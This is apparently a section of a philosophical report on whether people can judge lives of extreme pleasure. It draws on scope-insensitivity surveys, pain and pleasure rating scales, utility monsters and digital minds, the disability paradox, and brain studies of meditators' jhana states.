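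Schkade and Payne gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people and had them think aloud as they answered. They found no significant effect of the number of birds, but the median payment rose from $25 to $30 to $50 as the number increased, and Carson found a significant increase when he reanalysed the data taking the order of the three groups into account. This increase contradicts the claim that people ignore quantity altogether. It is less reassuring about our ability to imagine far more intense pleasure, because a hundred times as many birds only doubled the median payment. In another survey that Carson discusses, people would pay $28.54 on average to protect one wilderness area and $78.90 to protect all 57, although the single area had only about a tenth of the land.

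Carson points out that economic theory predicts that people will pay more for more of something they want, but not how much more. By contrast, a hedonist who measures a pleasure's value by its intensity and duration predicts that a pleasure a thousand times as intense and equally long is a thousand times as good. If judgements about pleasure grew as slowly as the medians in the bird study, doubling with every hundredfold increase, the more intense pleasure would seem less than three times as good.

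Later research hasn't ended the dispute. Maier, Caviola and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating (sequential) unit asking*, tried to help people take group size into account by asking what they would donate for one person, then for gradually larger groups. In four studies with 2,045 participants, donations for the whole group still didn't rise with its size. In a fifth study, 537 participants were asked to value the benefit instead of making a donation, and group size did affect their answers. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, dispute a claim by Desvousges and two others about when a survey's response to size is adequate.

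These studies are only indirect evidence about imagined pleasure. Donors have limited budgets and may want to do their fair share whatever the size of the problem. Someone rating another person's life has no such reason to hold back. On the other hand, anyone can picture one more bird, but the rater has never felt the extra pleasure.

### What one more point on the scale means

Calling one experience "a thousand times as pleasant" as another also assumes that pleasure has amounts we can compare as ratios. People usually report feelings on a scale from 0 to 10. Junge and Reisenzein (2016) say that emotion researchers generally treat equal gaps between such ratings as equal differences in feeling, though the ratings may show only which feeling is stronger. Even if the gaps were equal, a rating of 8 would mean a feeling twice as strong as a rating of 4 only if 0 meant no feeling at all.

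Gómez-Emilsson proposes that ratings of pleasure and pain are logarithmic, so that each extra point multiplies the intensity instead of adding a fixed amount. He starts from Weber's law, according to which the smallest change people can notice in a stimulus is a fixed fraction of that stimulus. Someone who can't tell 100 grams from 105 can't tell 200 from 210 either. One explanation is that the senses compress the signal before it reaches experience. Another is that the experience itself grows roughly in proportion to the stimulus, but we become worse at comparing experiences as they become more intense. Gómez-Emilsson thinks the second is closer to the truth for pleasure and pain.

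He also cites the people who made some of the scales. The entomologist Justin Schmidt rated insect stings from 1 to 4 after more than eighty species had stung him. A honeybee scores 2, a harvester ant 3 and a bullet ant 4, and Schmidt said that each level is like ten of the level below. On the KIP scale for cluster headaches, a 10 is ten times as intense as a 5. These ratios come from the makers' remarks and instructions, not from measurements, and "logarithmic" covers a huge range of possibilities, as the calculations in this table show.

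| If the scale works like this | A 10 compared with a 5 | Points above 10 for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Each point adds the same amount | 2 times as intense | 9,990 |
| Every five points multiply intensity by ten, as on the KIP scale | 10 times | 15 |
| Each point doubles intensity | 32 times | about 10 |
| Each point multiplies intensity by ten, as Schmidt said of stings | 100,000 times | 3 |

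Suppose that pleasure is rated from 1 (the faintest) to 10 (ecstasy), and that each point doubles the intensity. A life a thousand times as pleasant as a 10 would then rate about 20, but someone judging that life may imagine a pleasure only slightly beyond ecstasy. If she pictures an 11, which is twice as intense as her best moment, she is imagining one five-hundredth of the pleasure described. The life described is further above ecstasy than ecstasy is above the faintest pleasure, because going from 1 to 10 multiplies intensity by only 512.

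But if the logarithmic view is right, a thousandfold increase is also less foreign than it sounds, because someone who has felt both a 1 and a 10 knows what a 512-fold difference is like. If the scale is linear, the same person has experienced only a tenfold difference and has much less to go on.

Gómez-Emilsson and Chris Percy tested the idea with a small survey, reported in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023). They asked 97 people to rate their two most pleasurable and two most painful experiences from 0 to 10, and then to say how many times as intense the first was as the second. The median answer was twice, for both pleasure and pain. On a linear scale, an experience twice as intense as another would have twice the rating, but most ratings fell between 8 and 10, and three-quarters of people rated their greatest pleasure at 8.9 or higher. Of those who gave usable answers about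 pleasure, 88 per cent gave a larger ratio than their own ratings implied.

This is fair evidence that people compress their strongest feelings into the top of the scale, but weaker evidence for the paper's main claim, that the strongest human pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reason that six or seven doublings would cover that range, but the survey asked only about the top step, and the steps below it may be smaller. People also use "twice as good" loosely, and the authors acknowledge that some participants may have exaggerated.

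Michael Plant, a philosopher who studies the measurement of happiness, argues that people use 0-to-10 scales linearly because this is the simplest way to be understood. In a pilot survey by Samuelsson and colleagues, 56 per cent of respondents said they did. Kaiser and Oswald found that the chance of people changing a part of their life, such as a job or a home, rises roughly linearly with their dissatisfaction with it. Most of this evidence concerns life satisfaction, which may behave differently from pleasure. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that both sides could be right if people use the scale linearly up to about 8 or 9 and compress everything above that. If so, evidence from ordinary days would give us no information about the much more intense feelings compressed at the top.

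The top of the scale also depends on who is using it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* imagines a patient with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition, and a child with a skinned knee who both rate their pain at 7. If they compare their pain with a bright light instead, the patient may still say 7 while the child says 3. *The Measurement of Pleasure and Pain* warns that older methods don't give valid comparisons between people. So "a thousand times your best moment" may mean quite different amounts of pleasure to different readers.

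A more basic difficulty is saying what makes one pleasure a thousand times as intense as another. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose a thought experiment in which a person's pleasure slowly increases from nothing and she reports each time she notices a difference. Each report counts as one unit. But if Weber's law applies to pleasure itself, the count rises with the logarithm of intensity. If the smallest noticeable increase is 5 per cent, every doubling takes about 14 steps and a thousandfold increase about 140, wherever it starts. Measured in these steps, the thousandfold increase adds about 140 units and does not multiply the total by a thousand. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply to a similar point about pain that an increase too small to notice may still hurt. That may be true, but then noticeable steps are the wrong unit and we need another.

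### Utility monsters and digital minds

The difficulty of imagining great pleasure affects an argument against utilitarianism, the view that we should produce the greatest total well-being. Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more well-being from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Utilitarianism seems to imply that everyone should sacrifice themselves to the monster, and most readers find this absurd.

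Parfit replied that we can't really imagine a being whose life is millions of times as good as that of a well-off person. A reader probably pictures a greedy creature that enjoys its dinner somewhat more than we do, which wouldn't justify letting anyone starve. The word "monster" encourages this picture. But readers may also object to feeding the monster because they think people have rights or that the distribution is unfair. Someone with these objections could imagine the monster's joy perfectly, agree that its life is going extraordinarily well, and still refuse to feed it. The refusal is therefore weak evidence about the monster's well-being.

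In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Richard Yetter Chappell changes the example. He doubts that extending a good life would keep giving the monster enormous benefits, since the years after it has completed its main projects may add little. So he imagines that it starts in deep suffering, whose total badness has no plausible limit. This version is easier to judge in one respect, because the benefits are relief from suffering and readers don't have to imagine superhuman joy. But they have to grasp an immense length of time, which people are also bad at.

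In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2021) consider whether there could be "super-beneficiaries", minds that are better than any human at turning resources into their own well-being. A digital mind might run much faster than a brain, fitting many years of experience into a short time, or it might have a greater range of pleasure. People could also copy such minds cheaply in vast numbers. Shulman and Bostrom argue that this possibility poses a problem, to some degree, for most reasonable moral views, since even without violating anyone's rights, these minds could have stronger claims than humans to scarce resources.

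*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper it discusses does not distinguish one mind that outweighs a human from many minds that do so collectively. The distinction matters here because only a mind with a greater range of pleasure requires us to judge feelings that nobody has had. A million copies of a fairly happy mind require no pleasure beyond what we know, though a judge may be as insensitive to the number of copies as the shoppers were to the number of birds. A faster mind may just have a longer life from its own point of view.

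### Extrapolating from the best moments

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a way to think about much better lives without picturing them in detail. He asks readers to recall moments of joy, love or beauty that made them realise life could be better than they had known. In such moments, readers learned that something they cared about had a much wider range than they had thought, and he infers that the range extends much further still. Bostrom uses the same method in his "Letter from Utopia", and elsewhere imagines apes who see unlimited bananas as the main benefit of becoming human.

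Carlsmith supports the inference by noting that the brain runs on about 20 watts and that its signals travel at a few hundred metres per second at most, far below the physical limits. Evolution also got from mice to monkeys to humans through relatively small changes in brains, so he thinks it very unlikely that our best moments are the best possible. Remembering that those moments surprised us is enough to support the inference, even if we don't remember them vividly.

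Surprise at how good an experience feels is evidence about how well we imagine pleasure, because it lets us check a guess against experience, which we usually can't do for exotic lives. A teenager who falls in love may learn that her earlier guesses about happiness were far too low. But people also guess too high, as when a wedding or promotion they longed for turns out to be rather flat, and someone who considers only her best moments will miss these cases.

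Extrapolation also assumes the two points in dispute, that what made those moments good keeps increasing and that more of it keeps being better. Warmer bathwater, for example, is more pleasant only up to a point. A hedonist can correctly answer that heat is only a cause of pleasure, and that more pleasure can't be less pleasant. But this doesn't show that a mind could feel a thousand times as much pleasure, or that the life would be a thousand times as good for the person living it. Carlsmith thinks that if he is wrong, the most likely reason is that human beings can't value anything so much deeper and more intense than what they have now.

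We also can't tell from his examples which theory of well-being to accept. The best moments he describes combine joy with love, beauty and a sense of seeing the world clearly. A hedonist can imagine more of the joy, and an objective list theorist can imagine more of the love and understanding. Extrapolating from these moments therefore supports the claim that far better lives are possible more strongly than the claim that more pleasure is what would make them better.

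### Calculating instead of imagining

Step 1 of the argument, that judging a pleasure requires representing it, may be too strong. Nobody can picture the 150 million kilometres to the Sun, yet astronomers know it is about 390 times as far away as the Moon. They measure greater distances with a series of overlapping methods, using nearby objects to calibrate the measurements of remote ones. If we could measure pleasure in the same way, our limited ability to imagine it would matter much less.

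Trades might let us compare very different levels of pleasure in steps. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose asking people how many fairly pleasant days they would exchange for bland ones to get one more day as good as the best they have ever had. Suppose people who had felt two neighbouring levels of pleasure would give up two minutes at the lower level for one at the higher. If this held at each of ten steps, a minute at the top would be worth 1,024 minutes at the bottom, and nobody would need to compare the extremes directly.

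People's answers about what they would trade for intense pleasure could be very unreliable. In *The Idiot*, Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, has Prince Myshkin say that one would gladly give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss before a seizure. If the bliss lasts five seconds, he would give up about sixty million seconds of life for each second of it, and few people would treat that ratio as a measurement. A trade also reflects how much someone wants an experience, which may differ from how much they enjoy it. Patients who kept pressing the buttons on their brain stimulators, for example, may have wanted the current more than they enjoyed it. Some meditators report bliss far beyond ordinary pleasures, so they could compare levels that most people can't, but nobody can report on pleasure more intense than any human has felt.

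Even if we could measure exactly how much pleasure a life contains, we would need a theory of what pleasure contributes to well-being to infer how good the life is. Someone who multiplies intensity by duration and concludes that the life is a thousand times as good as an ordinary one has applied hedonism, so her conclusion can't be evidence for it. Calculation can therefore replace imagination when we want to know what a theory implies about a very pleasant life, but not when we want an independent judgment to test the theory.

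### Whether pleasure has a ceiling

Human pleasure may not go high enough for the problem to arise in its extreme form. A neuron needs a short rest after it fires, so the brain's activity must have some limit, although we can't infer from this where the limit is. Plant adds that intense feelings presumably use energy, so natural selection should have made them only as strong as they need to be to make us act. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that a brain may need a great deal of spare capacity for the rare occasions when many causes of pleasure coincide. That is possible, but natural selection would be unlikely to maintain a capacity that hardly anyone used.

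One man asked his doctors to turn down his brain stimulation because his happiness was almost too much. He may have been near the limit of the pleasure he could feel, or he may have found the feeling overwhelming because it was new. Even if human brains have such a limit, enhanced or digital minds might not. Hedonism applies to those minds too, so a hedonist would still have to say how good their lives would be.

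How far we can trust people's judgement depends partly on how intense human pleasure can get. If the greatest pleasure a human brain can produce is only twice as intense as the best moments people have now, someone who has had such moments is a reasonably good judge of the most pleasant human life.

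## What the disability paradox shows about outsiders' judgements

Millions of people live with disabilities that others dread, so researchers can compare what outsiders expect with what disabled people report. No such comparison is possible for superhuman pleasure, which nobody has felt. The *disability paradox* is the finding that many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life although outsiders expect a poor one. *The disability paradox* (Albrecht and Devlieger, 1999) reports interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3 per cent called their quality of life good or excellent. Nearly half did not, so the result is surprising only if we expected a much lower figure.

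Some outsiders clearly underestimate how highly disabled people rate their own lives. Gill (1999), in *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'*, a compilation by the campaign group Not Dead Yet, cites a study in which 86 per cent of people paralysed by injuries high in the spinal cord rated their quality of life as average or better. Only 17 per cent of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians thought their own quality of life would be average or better if they had the same injury.

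Life with locked-in syndrome is closer to the strange lives this report considers. Damage to the brainstem leaves a person conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, and many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. In *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their well-being from −5 (their worst period ever) to +5 (the best period of their life before the illness). Of the 65 people in the analysis, 47 (72 per cent) rated theirs at zero or above. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18.

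The missing people may have been the unhappiest, as Bruno and colleagues acknowledge. Even if all 103 of them were unhappy, 47 out of 168 people, or 28 per cent, would still count as happy. The happy people would then be a minority rather than a majority, but they would still disprove the claim that nobody could be happy in this condition. The sample was also less severely affected than the usual picture of the syndrome suggests, since 55 per cent had recovered some speech and 70 per cent some movement in their limbs.

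The respondents' answers about dying are harder to interpret. Only four of the 59 who answered the question about euthanasia wished for it, but just half of the happy group wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped. A person can enjoy her life and still think it has been long enough, or fear that she would survive a cardiac arrest in a worse state. She may also be less happy than her rating suggests, particularly if she needed a carer's help to give it.

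### Dialysis patients and healthy people's guesses

People might exaggerate their well-being in a questionnaire to please their carers or keep their spirits up. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005), Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues reduced this risk by asking people at random moments how they felt. They studied 49 patients with kidney failure, who needed a machine to filter their blood for about three hours three times a week, and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, sex and race. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer and rated their mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant) whenever it beeped. Participants also estimated their average mood in several situations.

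| Average mood, from −2 to +2 | Dialysis patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Remembered at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for a described life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for a life without kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The patients remembered their week accurately, which counts against the suggestion that they habitually exaggerate. Healthy people expected to feel bad on average if they were on dialysis, but the patients felt fairly good. The difference of 0.13 between the two groups' measured moods could be due to chance. With samples this small, the true difference could be as large as about 0.3, so the study doesn't show that dialysis has no effect on mood. But healthy people's estimate of their mood on dialysis was 1.05 points below their estimate for a typical week, which is about three times the largest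 plausible difference.

The patients made a similar mistake about health. They thought they would have averaged 1.16 if they had never had kidney disease, well above the 0.83 that healthy people actually averaged. Riis and colleagues suggest that the patients were imagining the joy of a cure rather than the ordinary life that would follow it. Dread of plugging in may likewise influence people's judgements about life in the experience machine.

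### Why outsiders and insiders disagree

One proposed cause is the *focusing illusion*, the tendency to exaggerate the importance of whatever we are thinking about. David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in California and the Midwest were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both groups expected Californians to be happier, probably because they were thinking about the weather. A person who imagines being paralysed may likewise think about the wheelchair and forget that she would still have friends, favourite programmes and quarrels with her brother.

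If outsiders are pessimistic because they overlook the parts of life that disability leaves alone, thinking about those parts should make them less pessimistic. The physician Peter Ubel and his colleagues tested this, and it didn't raise people's estimates of well-being with a disability. Estimates did rise when people thought about how they had adjusted to earlier misfortunes. Outsiders therefore seem to go wrong mainly by underestimating how much people adapt.

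*Hedonic adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999) defines adaptation as a reduction in the emotional intensity of favourable and unfavourable circumstances. People also adapt by learning new ways of doing things and changing their goals. *Happily Hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues) followed patients for six months after they were given a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Patients adapted when the colostomy was permanent but not when surgeons might later reverse it. Both groups had to manage the same kind of bag, so people may adapt partly by giving up hope of returning to their old life.

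Sceptics about the paradox have a different explanation, *scale recalibration*. A patient's standards may have fallen so far that she calls a feeling "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it "slightly pleasant". The survey of locked-in patients tried to limit this by tying the ends of the scale to each person's own past. If recalibration explained the disagreement, the gap between patients and outsiders should shrink when researchers define the points on a scale more clearly, but Riis and colleagues report that in earlier research it grew. *Are they really that happy?* (Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2008), which Ubel also co-wrote, describes a test for recalibration in people with and without lung disease or diabetes, and rules it out. So recalibration is probably not the main cause of the disagreement, although some patients may still have lowered their standards.

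A survey can also give too cheerful a picture if unhappy people refuse to take part or die before it begins. Locked-in patients who had lived with the condition longer were happier, which could mean that people gradually adapt or that unhappy patients die sooner. The dialysis study dealt with refusals better than most. Only 35 per cent of eligible patients took part, but the researchers offered a short questionnaire to 126 of those who declined, and 79 per cent answered. Their average mood score was 0.74, almost the same as the participants' 0.70. This is good evidence that the participants were typical of patients at those clinics, though it doesn't cover people who had stopped treatment and died.

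Outsiders may also imagine the wrong circumstances. *Explaining the disability paradox* (Fellinghauer, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2012) analysed a Swiss survey of 18,760 people and found that impairments were linked to how healthy people felt only through their social and economic circumstances and the limits on what they could do. It illustrates this with Tim, who uses a wheelchair but has a supportive wife and good equipment, and Bob, who is isolated and can't find work. An outsider who hears only about the impairment may picture Bob. The survey asked about health rather than well-being, and because it asked people only once, it can't establish what caused what.

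Outsiders can also miss problems that are less visible than a wheelchair. In *What underlies the difference between self-reported health and disability after stroke?*, Mavaddat, Sadler and colleagues (2021) interviewed eight people who rated their health as good or excellent despite significant disability, and seven who rated theirs as fair or poor despite very little disability. The second group often mentioned tiredness, pain and worry about the future.

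Knowing a disabled person well doesn't always correct these mistakes. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) report in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* that previous studies have found patients' quality of life to be better than their carers and relatives assume. Ijezie, Healy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 39 studies in *Quality of life in adults with Down syndrome* and found that adults with the condition rated their own quality of life higher than other people rated it.

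### Lasting losses and changing values

People often adapt only partly to disability. In 2007 Richard Lucas used long-running German and British surveys to compare people's life satisfaction before and after they became disabled. On average, it fell substantially and recovered little over the following years. In 2008 Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee found more recovery in British data, but they estimated that people regained only about 30 to 50 per cent of the loss, depending on the severity of the disability.

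These studies compared people with their own earlier selves, which the dialysis study couldn't do. They also measured life satisfaction rather than mood, which may recover while a person still thinks her life is worse than it was. But a lasting loss doesn't show that outsiders are right about its size. Someone's satisfaction could fall from 8 to 7 and stay there while her neighbours assume she is miserable.

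A recent Australian study, *An investigation of the longitudinal trajectory patterns of health-related quality of life* (Hashmi, Keating and colleagues, 2024), appears to challenge the paradox more directly. It followed 3,724 people who reported a disability in 2011 for up to ten years. Quality of life stayed low for 36.5 per cent and high for 33 per cent, improved from a moderate level for 18.9 per cent, and deteriorated for 11.6 per cent. The high group had fewer disabilities and tended to be better off. Hashmi and colleagues conclude that there is no paradox, because some disabled people fare better than others for reasons we can explain.

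The study does show that we shouldn't assume disabled people generally do well. But it can't test whether outsiders misjudge them. Its measure covers physical functioning, pain, energy, mental health, social life and limits on everyday roles, so a wheelchair user loses points for being unable to walk even if she is content. The measure's designers also weighted each problem by asking members of the public what risks they would take to avoid it, which means the score already incorporates outsiders' judgements. We also don't know how the participants scored before they became disabled.

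Even among disabled people, there may be no single insider's view of a condition. Albrecht and Devlieger attribute a good quality of life to a balance between body, mind and spirit and to harmonious relationships. This explanation is hard to test, because people who are happy with their lives will probably also describe them as balanced. Pols and Limburg (2015), in *A Matter of Taste?*, give a less tidy account of Dutch patients with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body and often makes swallowing dangerous. Many patients put off getting a feeding tube, which they saw as a sign of decline. Hospital researchers had to abandon a trial because patients wouldn't risk letting doctors decide when they got one. As eating became exhausting and frightening, patients came to see the tube as a relief. But some refused it because they thought it disfigured them, while others didn't care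 how it looked.

Pols and Limburg conclude that quality of life with the tube is a process rather than an outcome. A patient can be mistaken about a later stage of her own illness, much as a healthy person is mistaken about dialysis. But the patient who refused the tube because of how it looked may have cared more about her appearance than other people did, and may not have predicted anything wrongly.

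### Barnes and the charge of adaptive preference

The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks we should generally believe disabled people who say their lives are good. In *The Minority Body* (2016) she defends the "mere-difference" view that being physically disabled doesn't by itself make a person worse off. She accepts that disability can involve losses and that prejudice can make disabled people's lives worse. But many disabled people say they value being disabled, and Barnes argues that we wrong them if we dismiss what they say about their own lives because we find it hard to believe.

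Critics reply that such testimony may express an *adaptive preference*, one that people form because better options are closed to them. Jon Elster's example is the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Martha Nussbaum and others have worried about women who accept mistreatment because they have never had an alternative. If disabled people are content for similar reasons, their contentment may not show that their lives are going well.

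Barnes answers that adaptation isn't suspicious in itself. People adapt to their height and the country they were born in, and nobody infers that they are deceiving themselves. To discount a preference as adaptive, we need an independent reason to think that the person's situation is bad. Otherwise, a critic could use the same argument to dismiss a gay man who says he is glad to be gay. This seems right, and it means that the charge of adaptive preference can't establish that disability is bad, because we need other grounds for thinking so before we can use the charge to explain away testimony.

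Critics can try to provide those grounds. Most people think it would be wrong to blind a healthy infant, who has no career or habits to disrupt, and defenders of the mere-difference view have to explain why. Barnes can reply that it is wrong to interfere so drastically with someone who hasn't consented, whether or not the change leaves them worse off. The surveys showing lasting falls in satisfaction are another possible ground, though they don't separate the effects of disability from those of lost income and other people's prejudice.

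Those surveys also make disabled people more credible when they say their lives are going well, because the surveys show that they also say when things are going badly. If people called any life good once they had got used to it, their saying so would be no evidence that it was. But 18 of the 65 locked-in patients said they were unhappy, and people in the German and British surveys reported that their satisfaction had fallen.

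The studies of mood correct outsiders' predictions about how patients feel, but they don't show which theory of well-being is true. A kidney patient can feel nearly as good as her healthy neighbour and still badly want a new kidney. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, examine the role in public policy of both how people feel and what they would choose. Hedonism implies that only the patient's feelings matter to her well-being, while on a desire theory her unfulfilled wish for a kidney matters too. An objective-list theorist would ask about her friendships, knowledge and achievements, none of which require healthy kidneys.

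### What carries over to exotic lives

Graham (2021), in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, extends the lesson of the paradox to a condition that is much harder to imagine. Some patients diagnosed as vegetative are aware, and can show it in a brain scanner by imagining a game of tennis when asked. One man, presumed vegetative for twelve years, answered questions this way, saying that he wasn't in pain and that he enjoyed watching hockey on television. In one survey, 82 per cent of healthcare professionals said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a vegetative state.

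Graham argues that healthy people judge disability so inaccurately that the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims these aware patients' lives aren't worth living. That rule is sensible when deciding whether to let a patient die, but it gives us little reason to think that most of these patients are doing well. Other disabled people often adapt by talking to friends and finding new projects, which a patient who can answer questions only in a scanner can hardly do. The evidence from disability lowers our confidence that these patients' lives are bad, but we can't infer from it how good they are.

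Outsiders' errors about exotic lives are harder to correct than their errors about disability. Dialysis patients' mood was more than a point higher than healthy people guessed, so we know the direction and approximate size of the error and can correct the next healthy person's guess. We can't work out a similar correction for a simulated or greatly enhanced life, because there are no insiders to ask.

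People exaggerate how much a change will affect them, whether they expect it to be good or bad. They underestimate how quickly they adapt to good fortune as well as to bad. If someone dreads an enhanced life because she thinks she would be lonely, we should suspect that it would be less bad than she fears. Likewise, we should suspect that someone who expects to be ecstatic about her new abilities would soon take them for granted. So we can't infer from the disability paradox that strange lives, such as enhanced or wireheaded ones, are usually better than outsiders think. We also shouldn't adjust for adaptation when we judge a life of endless bliss, because the pleasure in that life, by definition, never fades.

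It would also be a mistake to adopt the rule that people are always right about how well their own lives are going. The woman kept in bliss by a device since birth would presumably say that her life was perfect, if she could attend to the question. The rule would make her right, and it would also vindicate Heathwood's billionaire, whose pill makes people want the life he has chosen for them.

We have good reasons to trust a disabled person's testimony more than the blissful woman's. Many disabled people have also lived without their disability, and their reports vary with how their lives are going. The woman's device would make her approve of her life whether or not friendship and knowledge were good for her. Her approval, though strong evidence that she feels bliss, is therefore no evidence about whether bliss is enough for a good life.

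A hedonist will object that her pleasure is what makes her life good, so it isn't distorting her judgement. We can't answer this by calling her preference adaptive, since we would first need an independent reason to think something is wrong with her life. The fact that her life seems obviously bad to us is a poor reason, because life on dialysis seemed that way to healthy people too. A better but still modest reason is that she seems worse off than a user of the experience machine who feels just as much pleasure.

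## What meditators' reports of bliss and cessation can establish

Nobody has lived the life of the woman kept in bliss since birth, but some meditators say they can enter intense bliss at will and return to ordinary life. They may therefore be able to take Mill's test from *Utilitarianism* (1861). Mill thought we should find out which of two pleasures is more valuable by asking people who know both and can enjoy both. If almost all of them prefer one and wouldn't give it up for any amount of the other, Mill considered it the better kind of pleasure, provided that their preference doesn't come from a feeling of moral obligation.

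Mill used the test to rank intellectual pleasures above bodily ones. He knew that some people who have enjoyed both end up choosing the bodily kind, and he replied that they had lost the capacity for the other. This may sometimes be true, but the same reply lets a defender of the test disqualify any judge who disagrees with them.

The philosopher L. A. Paul gives a reason why we might need such judges. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, such as seeing colour for the first time. Some of these experiences also change what a person cares about. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

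1. To choose rationally in the usual way, you have to estimate how valuable each outcome would be for you.
2. If an outcome's value depends on what it is like to live through, you can estimate it only if you know what that is like.
3. You can't know what a transformative experience is like until you have had it.
4. Therefore you can't choose for or against such an experience rationally in the usual way.

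Step 2 seems too strong. People can know that a shark attack would be bad without having been through one, and those who have had an experience can tell others something about its value. But their testimony may not be enough. In Paul's best-known example, all your friends have become vampires and say it is wonderful. They may be right, or becoming a vampire may make people approve of being one.

Meditators' reports raise two difficulties. The interviews behind *PROMISE*, a model of the effects of mindfulness meditation, include accounts of extreme happiness and other states that seem almost impossible to explain to anyone who hasn't had them. If so, outsiders' judgments about these states are weak evidence. But the people who can judge them have often practised for thousands of hours, which may have changed what they want.

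### The jhanas in order

The jhanas are eight states of deep absorption that Buddhists have described for over two thousand years. Meditators usually begin by concentrating on the breath. In the method that the writer Sasha Chapin describes in *Pure Pleasure Isn't What You Want, or, Notes on the Jhānas*, they then notice a pleasant sensation and focus on it. Feeling good is itself pleasant, so the pleasure builds. The descriptions in this table come from *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues, 2013), which also reports how one experienced meditator compared the first three states with ordinary pleasures.

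| Jhana | Reported quality | The meditator's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| First | Strong physical pleasure, with less awareness of the surroundings | Continuous multiple orgasms |
| Second | Joy throughout the body, with less physical pleasure | Unwrapping the birthday present you most wanted |
| Third | Deep contentment and serenity | The bliss after sex |
| Fourth | Equanimity, peace and stillness | None given |
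| Fifth to eighth | Infinite space, infinite consciousness, nothingness, and "neither perception nor non-perception" | None given |

Two people who say they have reached the first jhana may not have had the same experience. *The Spiral of Attention, Arousal, and Release* (Brahinsky, Mago and colleagues, 2024), a study based on interviews with ten practitioners, notes that some teachers count states lasting a few seconds, while others require an absorption that could last 30 or even 90 minutes without a stray thought or sensation. A fifth-century Buddhist manual, quoted in Asterisk's *manufacturing bliss*, says that only one person in a hundred or a thousand can manage each step. The same article reports that about 70 per cent of people at beginners' retreats run by the company Jhourney reached a jhana in under 40 hours of practice. Unless teaching has improved enormously, the two figures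 probably reflect different standards for what counts as a jhana.

### What brain scans can confirm

Hagerty and colleagues studied one meditator, a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice. In the scanner he rested, concentrated on his breath, and then went from the second jhana to the fifth, spending about two minutes in each. Compared with rest, activity fell in areas involved in sight, hearing and language, and rose in the nucleus accumbens and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, both part of the brain's reward system. The researchers also checked whether he was producing the joy by rocking slightly or recalling a happy scene. The drop in activity in the areas for movement, sight and hearing counts against both explanations.

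We learn least from this study about the first jhana, the most famous of the states. It made the man's head move, so he left it out of the scan, and the researchers discarded their electrical recordings of it because muscle tension had probably distorted them. In the second jhana, his reward system was only moderately active, although he described the joy as extreme. Hagerty and colleagues suggest that a modest reward signal feels stronger when most of the cortex is quiet. That is possible, but the scan would have looked the same if he had been exaggerating.

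The scan also doesn't show which jhana felt best. Activity in the nucleus accumbens peaked in the second jhana and fell to about its resting level in the third, which meditators describe as being as joyful as the second. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex peaked in the fourth, which they describe as less joyful. Ranking the jhanas by activity in these two reward areas would therefore give two different orders, both of which conflict with what meditators say.

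Twelve years later, Yang, Potash and colleagues reported a much larger study in a preprint, *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness* (2025). They scanned 20 meditators, who averaged about 20,500 hours of practice, in a powerful 7-tesla scanner. For comparison, most of the meditators also counted down from 10,000 in fives and recalled the events of the past week. During the jhanas, activity at neighbouring points became less synchronised in parts of the front of the brain and more synchronised in visual and other areas towards the back. The later jhanas differed from the earlier ones in a fairly regular way.

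After each session the meditators rated their experience from 1 to 10. They rated bliss for the first two jhanas only, contentment for the third, equanimity for the fourth, and "formlessness" for the rest. The ratings therefore measure how strongly each state had its expected quality. Someone who gave 8 for bliss and 8 for equanimity hasn't said that the two states felt equally good. Yang and colleagues name brain areas whose activity was associated with the ratings of equanimity and formlessness, but none for bliss.

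This study neither replicates nor contradicts the earlier finding about reward. It found less synchrony in the orbitofrontal cortex, where Hagerty and colleagues had found more activity, but synchrony and activity are different measures. The conditions were also far from ideal. The meditators lay on their backs in a noisy machine and had to press a button between states, and some slipped slightly into a jhana during the comparison tasks.

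Scans can nevertheless confirm that something unusual and repeatable is happening. Ganesan, Yang and colleagues scanned one man 27 times over five days and found that several of his brain networks behaved consistently from one session to the next (*Within‐subject reliability of brain networks during advanced meditation*, 2024). In the study by Hagerty and colleagues, activity in some areas began to change within about five seconds of the meditator signalling that he was moving to another jhana. This is good evidence that experienced meditators aren't just describing ordinary rest in extravagant language.

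A brain scan can't confirm how good a meditative state feels. Researchers learn which brain activity accompanies pleasure by asking people what they feel, or by watching how people and animals behave, so a scan is only as informative about pleasure as those comparisons. The comparisons come from studies of food, sex, music and money, and may not hold for a brain in deep absorption. Activity in the reward system can also reflect wanting rather than liking.

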